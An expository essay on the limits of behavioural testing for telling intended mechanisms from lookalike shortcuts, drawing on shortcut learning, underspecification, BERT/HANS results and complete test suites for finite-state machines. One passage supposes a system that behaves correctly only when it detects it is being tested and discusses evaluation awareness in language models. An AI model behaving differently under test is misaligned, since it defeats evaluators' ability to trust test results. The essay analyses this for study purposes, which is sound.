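# Can behavioural tests tell an intended mechanism from a shortcut that looks like it?

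## What does it mean for a shortcut to look like the intended mechanism?

A behavioural test runs a system on chosen inputs and checks the outputs. This is still the usual way to check whether machine-learning models, which are programs that get their behaviour from training on examples, work. Developers of conventional software can also read their code, but developers of a neural network have a very large set of numbers instead. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* that people specify how such models learn but not what they learn.

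A model can pass its tests by computing what its designers wanted, which is the intended mechanism, or by following some other rule that happens to give the right answer on every input the testers tried. Such a rule is a lookalike relative to that set of tests, and may stop being one if another test is added. Whether testing can expose a lookalike depends on how it differs from the intended mechanism, and some terms from software testing make these differences easier to see.

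### The parts of a test

*LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026), a review of attempts to have language models judge the output of programs, breaks a test into an input, the program, the output and the oracle, which is whatever supplies the correct answer. Its example is a function that should return true for leap years, which are the years divisible by 4, except those divisible by 100 but not by 400. If the function returns false for 1900, the tester can't decide whether that is correct without knowing from somewhere that 1900 was not a leap year.

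A careless version of the function returns true whenever the year is divisible by 4. It is right for every year from 1901 to 2099, because the only century year in that range, 2000, is divisible by 400. A tester could try all 199 years and find nothing wrong. Testing either 1900 or 2100 would reveal the mistake. Each is a distinguishing input, meaning one on which two mechanisms give different outputs. *Complete FSM Testing Using Strong Separability* (2025) gives a formal definition for machines with a finite number of states: an input sequence x separates two states s₁ and s₂ if and only if λ(s₁, x) ≠ λ(s₂, x), where λ(s, x) is the sequence of outputs the machine produces when it starts in state s and receives x. The definition also covers pairs of machines, since one can treat any state as a machine that starts there.

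A test suite is a finite set of inputs together with a way of judging the outputs, although *Intrinsic Properties of Complete Test Suites* (2015) uses the term for just a finite, non-empty set of input sequences. Either part can fail without the other. The way of judging is called a test oracle, a term that *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, traces to work by William Howden in 1978. The paper defines a ground-truth oracle as one that always gives the right answer, and adds that we can know it only in the most trivial cases. Leap years are one of those cases, so the tester who tried 199 years had a perfect oracle but still missed the fault because the suite lacked one input.

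*Position: Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests* (2026) describes this kind of failure in general terms. Let M(π) be the score an evaluation gives a system π, and let φ(π) be the property that the evaluators care about but cannot read off the score, such as robustness or a way of making decisions. If two possible systems π₁ and π₂ have M(π₁) = M(π₂) but φ(π₁) ≠ φ(π₂), then M does not identify φ. This holds even if nobody has built π₂. In *One Perturbation Is Not Enough*, Puyin and colleagues (2026) draw the practical consequence for one common lookalike, a system that merely ignores the input. If an evaluation cannot distinguish such a system from one that has the property, it does not support the decision based on it.

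The tester also has to choose the set of alternatives, which contains every mechanism that the system might be computing, given the tester's assumptions. If the set contains every conceivable program, no finite test suite is enough, because for any list of years some program is right on all of them and wrong on another year. Testers always assume a narrower set, though they seldom write it down.

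### Shortcut learning

Shortcuts, the lookalikes that have most troubled machine learning, are unintended rules that give right answers on the usual inputs and wrong ones elsewhere. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) grouped a wide range of known failures under this heading and used a toy example to show how they arise. They trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. But it had been classifying by location, so it did no better than random guessing when the researchers removed the link between position and category.

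At least three rules fit the training pictures: go by shape, go by location, or count the white pixels, since the moons are smaller than the stars. The standard machine-learning test cannot distinguish them. Researchers usually split one pool of examples at random into a training set and a test set, so both come from the same distribution (the test set is "independent and identically distributed", or i.i.d.). Any coincidence that holds throughout the training pictures therefore holds in the test pictures too. An out-of-distribution test uses pictures that differ systematically from the training pictures, but it can rule out a shortcut only if it removes the coincidence that the shortcut relies on. For example, giving the stars and moons random sizes would rule out pixel counting but not the location rule.

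A network's design affects whether it learns to use location or shape. The network in the experiment connected every unit to every unit in the next layer. The researchers say that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the image, could not have taken the location shortcut. The Gradient's *Shortcuts*, a popular account by some of the same researchers, therefore slightly overstates its case when it argues that location and shape are equally valid solutions to the training task, so that there is no reason to expect the network to prefer one. Still, the training data don't determine which rule the designers meant, and Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder".

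Shortcuts can also pass for the intended mechanism outside toy examples. Geirhos and colleagues describe a pneumonia classifier that worked on X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible in the scan, and to predict pneumonia largely from that hospital's pneumonia rate. They also report an anecdote, from a personal communication, about rats that seemed to find their way through a maze by the colour of its walls but were smelling the paint. In both cases the observers had assumed that a good score meant the strategy a human would use. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026) still use the concept for large language models. In *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, they define shortcuts as correlations in the training data that may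 not hold at test time. Their definition applies the word to the correlation rather than to the rule that exploits it, but it concerns the same failure.

### Two small machines

Strings of 0s and 1s are much easier to reason about exactly than pictures. Suppose the intended rule is to accept a string if it has an even number of 1s (zero counts as even) and reject it otherwise. A finite-state machine can carry out this rule. It reads the string one symbol at a time, is always in one of a few states, and accepts or rejects the string based on its final state.

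The intended machine has an accepting state, A, and a rejecting state, B. It starts in A. Each 1 switches it to the other state, and each 0 leaves it in the same state.

The lookalike accepts every string except those with exactly one 1. It also starts in an accepting state A and moves to a rejecting state B on the first 1, but on the second 1 it moves to a third state, C, which is accepting and which it never leaves. Again, a 0 leaves the state unchanged.

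| String | Number of 1s | Intended machine | Lookalike |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0 | ends in A, accepts | ends in A, accepts |
| 010 | 1 | ends in B, rejects | ends in B, rejects |
| 0110 | 2 | ends in A, accepts | ends in C, accepts |
| 111 | 3 | ends in B, rejects | ends in C, accepts |
| 1111 | 4 | ends in A, accepts | ends in C, accepts |

The two machines agree on every string with at most two 1s. They make the same moves until the second 1, which puts the intended machine in A and the lookalike in C. Both states accept, so the outputs still match. A third 1 sends the intended machine to B, which rejects, and leaves the lookalike in C. The shortest distinguishing input is therefore 111, and it is the only one among the 15 strings of length three or less (counting the empty one). In general, the machines disagree whenever the number of 1s is odd and at least three.

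Whether the lookalike counts as a shortcut depends on the usual inputs. It gets 502 of the 1,024 strings of length ten wrong, so if all strings are equally likely, it is a bad rule and almost any test would show it. But if the usual strings have twenty symbols, each with a 1% chance of being a 1, the lookalike gets only about one string in a thousand wrong. About nine times in ten, a test set of a hundred such strings will contain no distinguishing input, and the lookalike will then get a perfect score. A shortcut also need not be simpler than the intended mechanism, since this one has three states and the intended machine has two.

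### The same function by another route

Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, trained small transformers, the kind of network behind current language models, to track the states of machines such as one that records whether the number of 1s so far is even. The training strings had 100 symbols, on average half of them 1s. The best transformers got more than 99% right on new strings of the same kind, but accuracy fell as the proportion of 1s moved away from a half. The researchers suggest that the networks count the 1s and then compute whether the total is even, and that training included too few unusually high or low totals for the networks to get those right. Recurrent networks, which read one symbol at a time and carry a state forward, remained perfectly accurate.

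A system that counts the 1s correctly and then checks whether the total is even will give the same answer as the two-state machine on every string, so counting is not in itself a mistake. Liu and colleagues use "shortcut" to mean a computation that gets the same results in far fewer sequential steps. In their experiments, counting became a shortcut in the sense of Geirhos and colleagues because the networks had learned it only in part.

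The counter and the two-state machine compute the same function, because they give the same output for each input. They differ in their algorithm, the way they find that output. *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm* (Yanofsky, 2010) gives the example of mergesort and quicksort, which are different algorithms for the function "sort" and can each be implemented by many different programs. Yanofsky admits that whether two programs implement the same algorithm is a subjective decision. Whether they compute the same function has a definite answer, since a single input with two different outputs shows that they don't, though no general procedure can decide for every pair of programs whether such an input exists.

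Cognitive science has its own terms for this. Pylyshyn called two systems weakly equivalent if they compute the same function, and strongly equivalent if they also use the same algorithm built from the same basic operations (as described in *Process-Constituted Intelligence*, Richardson, Varlet and colleagues, 2026). The Turing test checks whether a machine's answers can pass for a human's, so it tests only for weak equivalence.

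### Three ways to differ

Can behavioural tests tell the intended mechanism from a lookalike? The answer changes with the kind of difference between them.

Often the two mechanisms differ on some input that nobody has tried, as with the even-number machine and its lookalike, the two leap-year functions, and the rules for stars and moons. One well-chosen input is enough to separate any such pair, but it is hard to choose without knowing what the lookalike is. Whether a finite set of tests can rule out all the wrong candidates depends on how far the tester can narrow the alternatives, for example by limiting the number of states they can have.

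A different problem arises when behaviour depends on whether the system is being tested. A machine might contain both rules, and apply the even-number rule if something marks the string as a test and the lookalike's rule if nothing does. It would correctly reject 111 in every test and wrongly accept it in use, and adding more strings to the suite would not help. For language models, the term is evaluation awareness. Benchmarking relies on the assumption that behaviour under test is informative about behaviour in deployment. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, note that this assumption can fail if models infer that they are being evaluated and respond accordingly. In all six openly available models that they examined, a simple classifier applied to the model's internal activity could distinguish test prompts from real users' prompts better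 than chance. This is evidence that the models carry the information, but not that they act on it. If "input" includes the surroundings, as in Barr and colleagues' broad notion of a stimulus, then a distinguishing input exists here too, namely 111 in ordinary use. But the tester cannot present that input as long as testing leaves a trace that the system detects, so tests are informative to the extent that the system cannot tell them from ordinary use.

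Some mechanisms agree on every possible input and differ only inside, like the two-state machine and a flawless counter. Comparing their outputs cannot separate them. Barr and colleagues count running time and power consumption among the things a tester may observe, and these could reveal a difference. Otherwise someone has to look inside the system. That is not always worth the effort, since a designer who wants only correct verdicts on strings can use either mechanism. But Richardson and colleagues hold that intelligence consists in the process and not in its products, so they could not accept a machine as intelligent merely because it matched human answers.

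## Do models with the same test scores really work differently?

It is easy to write two rules by hand that work differently but agree on the usual inputs, like the even-number machine and its lookalike. The same can happen with trained models. Researchers have run one training procedure many times, changing only the random numbers it uses, and have often found large differences between the resulting models that did not show up in ordinary test scores.

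### Underspecification

Training a network starts from random values for some or all of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and uses the training examples in a random order. A number called the seed determines both, so changing the seed produces a different model from the same data and training procedure.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that score equally well on examples held out from training. Let P be the distribution that the training examples come from. The risk of a model f is its average error on new examples from P, or R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], where X is an input, Y is the correct answer and ℓ is the penalty for getting it wrong. Let F* be the set of models that the procedure could return and whose risk is about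 as low as possible. If the models in F* behave differently on inputs unlike those drawn from P, a procedure that selects only for low risk has no basis for choosing between them. It may return a shortcut even though F* also contains the intended mechanism.

Models learn other shortcuts because they improve the test score. Doctors sometimes draw ink marks around skin lesions that they think are cancerous, and the marks may reflect information that isn't in the photograph. If they do, a classifier that ignores the ink will score worse on held-out photographs, so we should expect every high-scoring model to use it. D'Amour and colleagues call this a structural failure, and retraining with a new seed would not remove it. Underspecification instead makes retrained copies disagree. D'Amour and colleagues therefore looked for a wide spread between copies on stress tests, which are inputs designed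 to probe a particular behaviour, as well as for a drop in the average score.

In one case study, researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs, changing only the random seed. On ordinary test photographs the copies averaged 75.9% correct, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. The stress test used the same photographs with artificial damage. On heavily pixelated ones the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points, about twenty times as large. A copy's accuracy on ordinary photographs poorly predicted its accuracy on damaged ones. Even on the undamaged photographs, two copies gave different answers 16% of the time, which can't be seen from their overall scores. Thirty copies of a larger and more accurate classifier showed the same problem. They averaged 86.2% on ordinary photographs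 with a standard deviation of 0.09 points, but on photographs with altered contrast the standard deviation was 1.9 points.

Another case study used BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. The researchers trained five copies from scratch with different seeds, then made 20 fine-tuned versions of each (trained further on a narrower task) to rate how similar two sentences are. All 100 resulting models matched human ratings about equally well, with correlations from 0.87 to 0.90. For the stress test, the researchers checked whether each model rated a sentence such as "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a woman is walking" or "a man is walking". They repeated this for many professions and compared the results with the share of women in each profession in US employment statistics. A model that ignored gender would show a correlation near zero. The correlations ranged from about 0.3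 to 0.7, so every model relied on the stereotype to some extent, but some did so much more than others. A model's reliance on the stereotype was only weakly related to its accuracy on the main task (a rank correlation of 0.21).

D'Amour and colleagues found a similar spread in models that read retinal photographs and in models that predict kidney injury from hospital records. Their evidence from skin photographs was weaker, since sampling noise could explain most of the variation. They note that their method understates the problem, because in most cases they changed only the seed. They suspect that also varying other routine choices, such as the optimisation algorithm or the learning rate, would produce many more models with equally good scores.

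### A hundred copies of BERT

In the best-known experiment of this kind, *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT 100 times on natural language inference, using examples from a large dataset called MNLI. In this task, the model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis (if the premise is true, the hypothesis must be too), contradicts it or does neither. All 100 runs began with the same trained BERT and differed only in the starting weights of a small classifier on top of it and the order of the examples.

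On 9,815 held-out MNLI pairs, all 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On average, any two copies gave the same label to 93.1% of the pairs. Every copy was right on the same 6,526 pairs and wrong on the same 526. Given these results, it would have been reasonable to treat the copies as interchangeable.

The researchers then tried HANS, a test that McCoy and Linzen had built earlier with Ellie Pavlick. It targets three shortcuts that a model could pick up from MNLI. One is word overlap, the assumption that a premise entails any hypothesis made up of its own words. The other two are narrower versions. One applies only when the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise, and the other only when it is a complete grammatical part of the premise. For each shortcut, HANS has five kinds of pair on which the shortcut gives the right answer and five on which it gives the wrong one, 30 kinds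 in all. Any pair on which the shortcut gives the wrong answer is a distinguishing input between the shortcut and the intended mechanism. The only possible answers are entailment and non-entailment, so guessing would score 50%.

The copies scored 93% to 98% on pairs where word overlap gave the right answer, but anywhere from 5% to 55% where it gave the wrong one. The table shows the five kinds of pair where it gave the wrong answer. In all of them, the premise does not entail the hypothesis.

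| Kind of pair | Premise | Hypothesis | Lowest copy | Highest copy | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | The doctor visited the lawyer. | The lawyer visited the doctor. | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| Prepositional phrase | The tourist by the manager saw the artists. | The artists saw the manager. | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| Relative clause | The actors saw the author who the judge advised. | The author saw the judge. | 9% | 67% | 33% |
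| Conjunction | The doctors saw the athlete and the judge. | The athlete saw the judge. | 12% | 72% | 45% |
| Passive | The student was stopped by the doctor. | The student stopped the doctor. | 0% | 4% | 1% |

The swapped pairs need only the most basic grammar, yet accuracy on them ranged from 0.0% to 66.2%. Even the best copy got about a third of the swaps wrong, and no copy got more than 4% of the passives right. It seems that none of the 100 copies had learned the intended mechanism, though they differed a great deal from one another.

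McCoy and colleagues think that many solutions fit the training data equally well and that BERT has too few built-in preferences to settle on one, so chance decides. They guessed that the copies would vary even more if someone also repeated BERT's original training. D'Amour and colleagues did this, training five new BERTs and fine-tuning each 20 times. Accuracy on MNLI stayed between 83.4% and 84.4%, while accuracy on HANS varied with both the original training and the fine-tuning. The rank correlation between the two scores was 0.07, so picking the copy with the best MNLI score would barely have helped to find one that did well on HANS.

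### Two regions of the loss landscape

Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, found evidence that the copies differ in more than their thresholds. Different answers on HANS aren't enough to show this. The HANS pairs of one kind are all very alike, so if the copies worked in much the same way and were all close to undecided about those pairs, a slight shift in the threshold could flip hundreds of answers at once.

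The researchers studied the loss landscape of the same 100 models. A loss landscape is like a map on which each point is a possible setting of a network's weights and the height is the loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. To compare two models with weights θ₁ and θ₂, they computed the blend αθ₁ + (1 − α)θ₂ for values of α between 0 and 1 and measured each blend's loss on ordinary MNLI examples. If the loss stays low for every blend, the two models lie in the same valley.

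Juneja and colleagues blended the five copies that were best at the word-overlap pairs and the five that were worst. Blends of two good copies kept a low loss, and so did blends of two bad ones, but the loss rose between a good copy and a bad one. The good and bad copies therefore sat in separate valleys of low loss. Models trained to recognise paraphrased questions showed similar valleys. In that experiment, models near the border between valleys sometimes crossed it with more training, while those in the middle of a valley became more firmly settled there.

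However, models in the better valley tended to rely on the shortcut based on grammatical parts, not on the intended mechanism. That shortcut requires some sensitivity to sentence structure, while models in the other valley treated a sentence more like an unordered bag of words. The two groups' ordinary MNLI scores also differed somewhat, though all fell within the same narrow range.

A ridge alone doesn't prove that two networks compute different things. Renumbering a network's hidden units also moves it to another place on the map, without changing any output. That is an unlikely explanation here, because all the copies started from the same BERT. In *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) also joined the early layers of one copy directly to the later layers of another. When they joined the copies early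 in the network, almost any two worked well together. When more than about three quarters of the layers came from the first copy, joining a good copy to a bad one lowered accuracy a lot, while joining two from the same group still barely lowered it. The copies therefore seem to process sentences in compatible ways at first and to diverge near the end. Both studies detected the split with ordinary MNLI examples, but they needed access to the weights.

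### Newer models

BERT is small by current standards, and newer models rely less on word overlap. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) compared it with RoBERTa, a successor with the same basic design but more thorough training. On HANS as a whole, where always answering "entailment" earns 50%, BERT averaged about 52% and RoBERTa 74.5%, with a standard deviation of only 1.4 points over three seeds for RoBERTa. But the shortcut has not disappeared. In *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter version of LLaMA 3.1 scored about 92% on MNLI, well above any of the 100 BERTs, yet it got 98.9% of the entailed HANS pairs right and only 42.3% of the non-entailed ones.

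A result for one model can't show how much training runs vary. That takes repeated runs, which *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) notes are rare for large models because of the cost. The closest recent repeat of the BERT experiment is *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026), which ran pretraining, the long first stage of training on general data, 278 times with different seeds. The final losses all fell within a 5% band. It then fine-tuned every model on the same task. Models that never generalised beyond the kind of examples used in fine-tuning did as well on held-out examples of that kind as models that did generalise.

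The seed used for fine-tuning mattered much less. When the researchers fine-tuned seven of the pretrained models 14 times each, only the borderline ones varied much. If that holds generally, the public BERT may have been a borderline case, which would explain why fine-tuning seeds alone had such a large effect on it. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in safety training. Which prompts a model failed to refuse correlated at 0.98 between copies from one pretraining run and at 0.81 between copies from different runs on the same data.

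Some evidence also suggests that larger models vary less. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured how much models trained with different seeds differ in their next-word predictions. Late in training, the larger models grew more alike again, while the smaller ones never did. But this is an average over words, and agreement was weaker on infrequent ones. The BERT copies also agreed closely on ordinary examples. So reliance on this shortcut has fallen on average, but equally good runs still vary widely in models cheap enough to train many times, and it is an open question whether they do in the largest models.

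### Would a larger ordinary test have been enough?

Perhaps 9,815 pairs were too few. Counts in *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* (Zhang and Pavlick, 2025) make it possible to check this. Of the 391,722 MNLI training pairs examined, 2,380 have a hypothesis made up entirely of words from the premise, and 2,139 of those are entailments. The word-overlap shortcut is right about nine times out of ten when it applies, and only 241 pairs go against it, or about one in 1,600 of all the pairs examined.

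At that rate, the held-out set contains about six such pairs. A copy that gets all six wrong scores 0.06 percentage points lower than an otherwise identical copy that gets them all right. The scores of the 100 copies were spread over 1.2 points, so nobody would notice a difference that small.

A test set ten times as large would contain about sixty of these pairs, but the expected gap would still be 0.06 points because the score is a percentage. The larger set would only make the estimate of the gap more precise. Two copies disagree on about 7% of MNLI pairs, so it could take over 700,000 labelled pairs to distinguish a gap this small from chance. Even then, the tester would learn only that one copy was very slightly better, not why.

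More generally, let d be the probability that two models give different answers to a random example from P. Their true accuracies on P can differ by at most d. The probability that n random examples include no distinguishing input is (1 − d)ⁿ, so if d is tiny, n must be very large for the test to be likely to include one. If d is zero, no amount of data from P will distinguish the models. This could happen with the retinal photographs, where D'Amour and colleagues' stress test used a type of camera that never appeared in training. They describe the problem as a lack of "positivity", a term from causal inference for the requirement that every case to be compared has some chance of appearing in the data. A larger test also doesn't make F* smaller, because the models in F* have nearly the same risk on P itself.

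The suggestion is partly right, because a large ordinary dataset may well contain some distinguishing inputs. A tester who suspects word overlap could score the 241 pairs that contradict that shortcut separately, which might well expose a large difference between copies. But this works only if the tester already suspects a particular shortcut, and then it is easier to write such pairs directly, as in HANS, or to build them from a formal model of the task.

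Testing one model on more questions also doesn't show what another training run would produce. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) fine-tuned a language model repeatedly with different seeds and tested it on a benchmark of 1,000 questions. The choice of questions gave an uncertainty of about 3.4 points either way. Adding questions would reduce that uncertainty but not the variation between training runs, which was roughly twice as large.

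More training data from the same source may make models with equal scores only slightly more alike. Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025), in *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, trained pairs of models to predict whether prostate cancer patients would be alive ten years after treatment. In each pair, one model had to follow rules that clinicians had agreed on, for example that a more advanced cancer never improves the predicted chance of survival, while the other could fit the data freely. Beyond a few hundred training patients, the two scored equally well. As the training sets grew to 8,000 patients, their predictions for individual patients moved closer together, but then the gap levelled off above zero. Some gap is expected because only one model had to follow the rules, so it doesn't measure only chance differences between runs. But even with about 68,000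 training patients, roughly eight times as many, a free model still broke the clinicians' rule by predicting better survival at some more advanced cancer stages, and this difference between the models did not show in their scores.

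## When can a finite set of tests single out one mechanism?

No finite test suite can rule out every wrong program, even if we consider only finite-state machines. As Vaandrager and Melse (2024) explain in *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines*, if the longest test has N symbols, a machine can behave correctly for the first N symbols and go wrong after that. A finite suite can therefore single out one machine only within a limited set of alternatives, and the useful results in this area concern which limits are enough.

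The philosopher Saul Kripke made a similar point about arithmetic in 1982. Suppose someone has only ever added numbers smaller than 57. Their answers fit addition, but they also fit a rule Kripke called "quus", which gives the sum if both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. Quus gives 5 for 68 + 57, so an answer of 125 would rule out this version of quus, but not one with a higher threshold. Kripke's sceptic is clearly right that the person's past answers fit both rules, but goes further than a tester needs to by doubting that any fact about the person, even a fact about their mind, could show that they meant plus.

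### The ideal test criterion

In 1975 John Goodenough and Susan Gerhart asked what would make a set of tests so thorough that any program that passed it had to be correct. *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy*, by Zhu, Hall and May, describes their answer. A test criterion is a rule for deciding which test sets count as thorough. Goodenough and Gerhart called a criterion reliable if all the test sets that satisfy it give the same verdict on the program, and valid if, for every error in the program, at least one of those sets reveals it. If a criterion has both properties, a program that passes one of those sets must be correct, because an error would make it fail at least one set and therefore all of them.

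The careless leap-year function, which returns true for every year divisible by 4, shows that a criterion can have one of the two properties without the other. The criterion "any ten years from 1901 to 2099" is reliable because the function passes every such set, but it isn't valid because none of the sets reveals the mistake. "Any ten years" is valid because some sets include 1900, but it isn't reliable because others don't. "Any ten years including 1900" has both properties for this function, but it isn't reliable if the function has a different fault, such as returning false for every century year, including 2000. A tester would therefore have to know the mistake to choose a criterion that is both reliable and valid for finding it.

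Elaine Weyuker and Thomas Ostrand raised a related objection in 1980. For any given program, every criterion is either reliable or valid, or both. If a criterion isn't reliable, the program passes some of the test sets that satisfy it and fails others. The failures reveal an error, so the criterion is valid. Having just one of the properties is therefore no sign of a good criterion, and which one a criterion has depends on the program.

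William Howden showed in 1976 that no computable criterion meets both requirements. One way to see the difficulty is to imagine a procedure that takes any two programs and lists finitely many inputs such that, if the programs agree on those, they agree on every input. Running both programs on the listed inputs would then determine whether they compute the same function, which no general procedure can do. According to Zhu and colleagues, researchers then seem to have turned from ideal criteria to practical approximations.

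### Tests relative to a set of alternatives

Good enough tests can exist despite Howden's result. Timothy Budd and Dana Angluin distinguished two notions of correctness in 1982, and Bergadano and Gunetti's *Testing by Means of Inductive Program Learning* defines a kind of test set for each. Under the first definition, a test set T is sufficient for a program P if P's agreement with a correct program on every input in T implies that the two agree on all inputs. Such a set always exists, because the empty set is sufficient if P is correct, and a single input on which the two programs differ is sufficient if P is faulty. But the tester can't tell which case applies without already knowing whether P is correct.

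In the second, the tester has no correct program to compare with, only a set of alternatives that should include a correct one. T is adequate for P relative to that set if every alternative that computes a different function from P gives a different output from P on at least one input in T. If the tester checks P's outputs on T and finds them all correct, then P agrees on T with the correct program in the set. Because T is adequate, P must then agree with that program on every input. This argument fails if the set contains no correct program.

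If the set of alternatives is finite, an adequate test set always exists and needs at most one input per alternative. Bergadano and Gunetti wrote a program that looks for one. Starting with no tests, it searches for an alternative that matches all of P's outputs so far, then for an input on which that alternative and P differ. If it finds such an input, it adds it to the tests. If the two are equivalent, it discards the alternative. It stops when no alternative is left. No general method can establish that two programs are equivalent, so the program stops searching for an input after a time limit and may discard an alternative that differs from P.

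A few tests can also be enough when there are infinitely many alternatives. In *A General Testability Theory*, Rodríguez, Llana and Rabanal (2013) consider all programs that compute a strictly increasing or strictly decreasing function on the integers, where the specification asks for an increasing one. Two inputs, 3 and 5, are enough, since the function is increasing exactly when f(3) < f(5). The tester doesn't learn which increasing function the program computes, but any of them is acceptable. Rodríguez and colleagues call a test suite complete if it separates all the acceptable systems from all the unacceptable ones, and they allow for many acceptable systems. This suits learned models better than requiring the tests to identify one exact function, since the designers of a classifier or a chatbot would usually accept many.

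Randomness causes a different problem. Rodríguez and colleagues compare a machine that always answers b to input a with one that may answer b or c. If c is wrong, the second machine is faulty, but it could keep answering b however many times it is tested. If it answers c with a fixed probability p on each try, the chance of missing the fault in n tries is (1 − p)ⁿ, which shrinks as n grows but never reaches zero. If a language model picks its words partly at random, one good answer to a prompt is therefore weak evidence that it will always answer that prompt well.

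### A complete suite for the even-number machine

Finite-state machines are the classic case in which a simple limit on the alternatives makes a finite suite sufficient. In conformance testing, the tester has a complete description of the intended machine and wants to know whether a system whose internals can't be inspected behaves the same way. The tester assumes that the system is also a finite-state machine and sets an upper limit on its number of states, at least as high as the number in the intended machine. In the 1970s, Vasilevskii and Chow independently found how to construct a finite suite that rules out every wrong machine within that limit.

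Kocsis, Koenders and colleagues (2026), in *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata*, set out their method, the W-method, for machines that accept or reject strings. It builds each test from four parts:

1. A string that leads from the start to some state of the intended machine. The tester chooses one such string for each state, and uses the empty string for the start state.
2. Either nothing or one further symbol, so that the tests take every transition out of every state.
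3. Any string of up to m − n symbols, including the empty one.
4. A string from a set that separates the states. For any two states that behave differently, the set must contain a string that the machine accepts from one of them and rejects from the other.

The suite contains every combination of these parts. If C is the set of strings that reach the states, W is the separating set and Σ is the alphabet, the suite is C · Σ^≤(m−n+1) · W, where the middle term is the set of all strings of at most m − n + 1 symbols. The tester returns the system to its start state before each test and compares the system's verdict with the intended machine's.

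The machine that accepts strings with an even number of 1s has two states, so n = 2. The empty string, written ε, leads to the accepting state A, and the string 1 leads to the rejecting state B. These verdicts distinguish the two states without further input, so the separating set needs only ε.

Suppose first that m = 2. The third part is then always empty. The tests starting from ε are ε, 0 and 1, and those starting from 1 are 1, 10 and 11. The string 1 appears twice, so there are five different tests.

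These five tests are enough. A system that passes accepts ε and rejects 1, so these two strings must lead to different states. The system has at most two states, so it has no others, and its verdict always shows which one it is in. Reading 1 takes it from the first state to the second. It accepts 0, so reading 0 in the first state leaves it there. It rejects 10, so reading 0 in the second state leaves it there too. It accepts 11, so reading 1 in the second state takes it back to the first. These are all the transitions, and they match the intended machine's, so the five tests determine how the system responds to infinitely many strings.

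The three-state lookalike, which accepts every string except those with exactly one 1, also passes all five tests. The tester assumed at most two states and the lookalike has three, so the method hasn't failed. With m = 3, the third part can be empty, 0 or 1, and the suite grows to 11 tests: all seven strings of up to two symbols, plus 100, 101, 110 and 111. The lookalike fails this suite because it wrongly accepts 111.

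The m − n extra symbols are enough because a system that passes the suite must have at least n different states, one for each state of the intended machine, which leaves at most m − n others. The shortest route from the known states to any of the others enters a new state at every step, so it has at most m − n steps. The tests therefore reach every state the system can get into and take every transition out of it. The separating strings then check that each transition leads to a state that behaves as it should.

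For the even-number machine, the suite consists of all 2^m − 1 strings of up to m − 1 symbols and the 2^(m−1) strings of exactly m symbols that start with 1, for a total of 3·2^(m−1) − 1 strings.

| Most states allowed (m) | Tests needed | Longest test |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 2 symbols |
| 3 | 11 | 3 symbols |
| 4 | 23 | 4 symbols |
| 12 | 6,143 | 12 symbols |
| 22 | 6,291,455 | 22 symbols |

### The price of extra states

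Each additional state that the tester allows for in the system roughly doubles the test suite, while additional states in the intended machine enlarge it much less. In *On the Correspondence Between Conformance Testing and Regular Inference*, Berg, Grinchtein and colleagues (2005) give a worst-case size proportional to n² times the number of input symbols when the system has no more states than the intended machine, which has n. Vaandrager and Melse mention a model of the FreeBSD operating system's TCP server, which handles network connections. The model has 55 states and 13 inputs, so the formula gives around 40,000 tests. A computer can run that many, but it could not try every sequence of a hundred inputs.

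No way of choosing tests avoids this doubling. A machine with 22 states can follow the even-number rule perfectly until someone enters one particular sequence of 21 symbols. It uses two states for the rule and 20 to track how much of the sequence has been entered. There are 2,097,152 such sequences, and the tester doesn't know which one matters. A suite that rules out every wrong machine with 22 states must therefore contain all of them, so it needs at least about two million symbols in total. Vaandrager and Melse trace such "combination lock" machines to Edward Moore, an early theorist of finite-state machines.

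They also argue that counting states is the wrong way to limit the alternatives. A tester who can't see inside a system can rarely justify a small limit on its number of states, since each additional yes-or-no variable in a program can double that number. They propose assuming instead that every state of the system can be reached by a string that reaches a state of the intended machine, followed by at most k more symbols. They prove that several existing methods, including the W-method, produce test suites that are complete under this assumption, with k in place of m − n.

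With this change, the same tests rule out many more wrong machines. For the even-number machine, the 11 tests for m = 3 also rule out wrong machines with up to five states, as long as every state is within one symbol of those that ε and 1 reach. By the same formula, the 6,143 tests for m = 12 cover machines with up to 3,071 states, if every state is within ten symbols. For the FreeBSD model, k = 2 allows up to 9,309 states. The tests still miss the combination lock, because its last hidden state is 20 symbols away. The amount of testing needed to find a fault depends on how long a sequence it takes to reach it, and a system can have thousands of extra states that are all reachable by short sequences.

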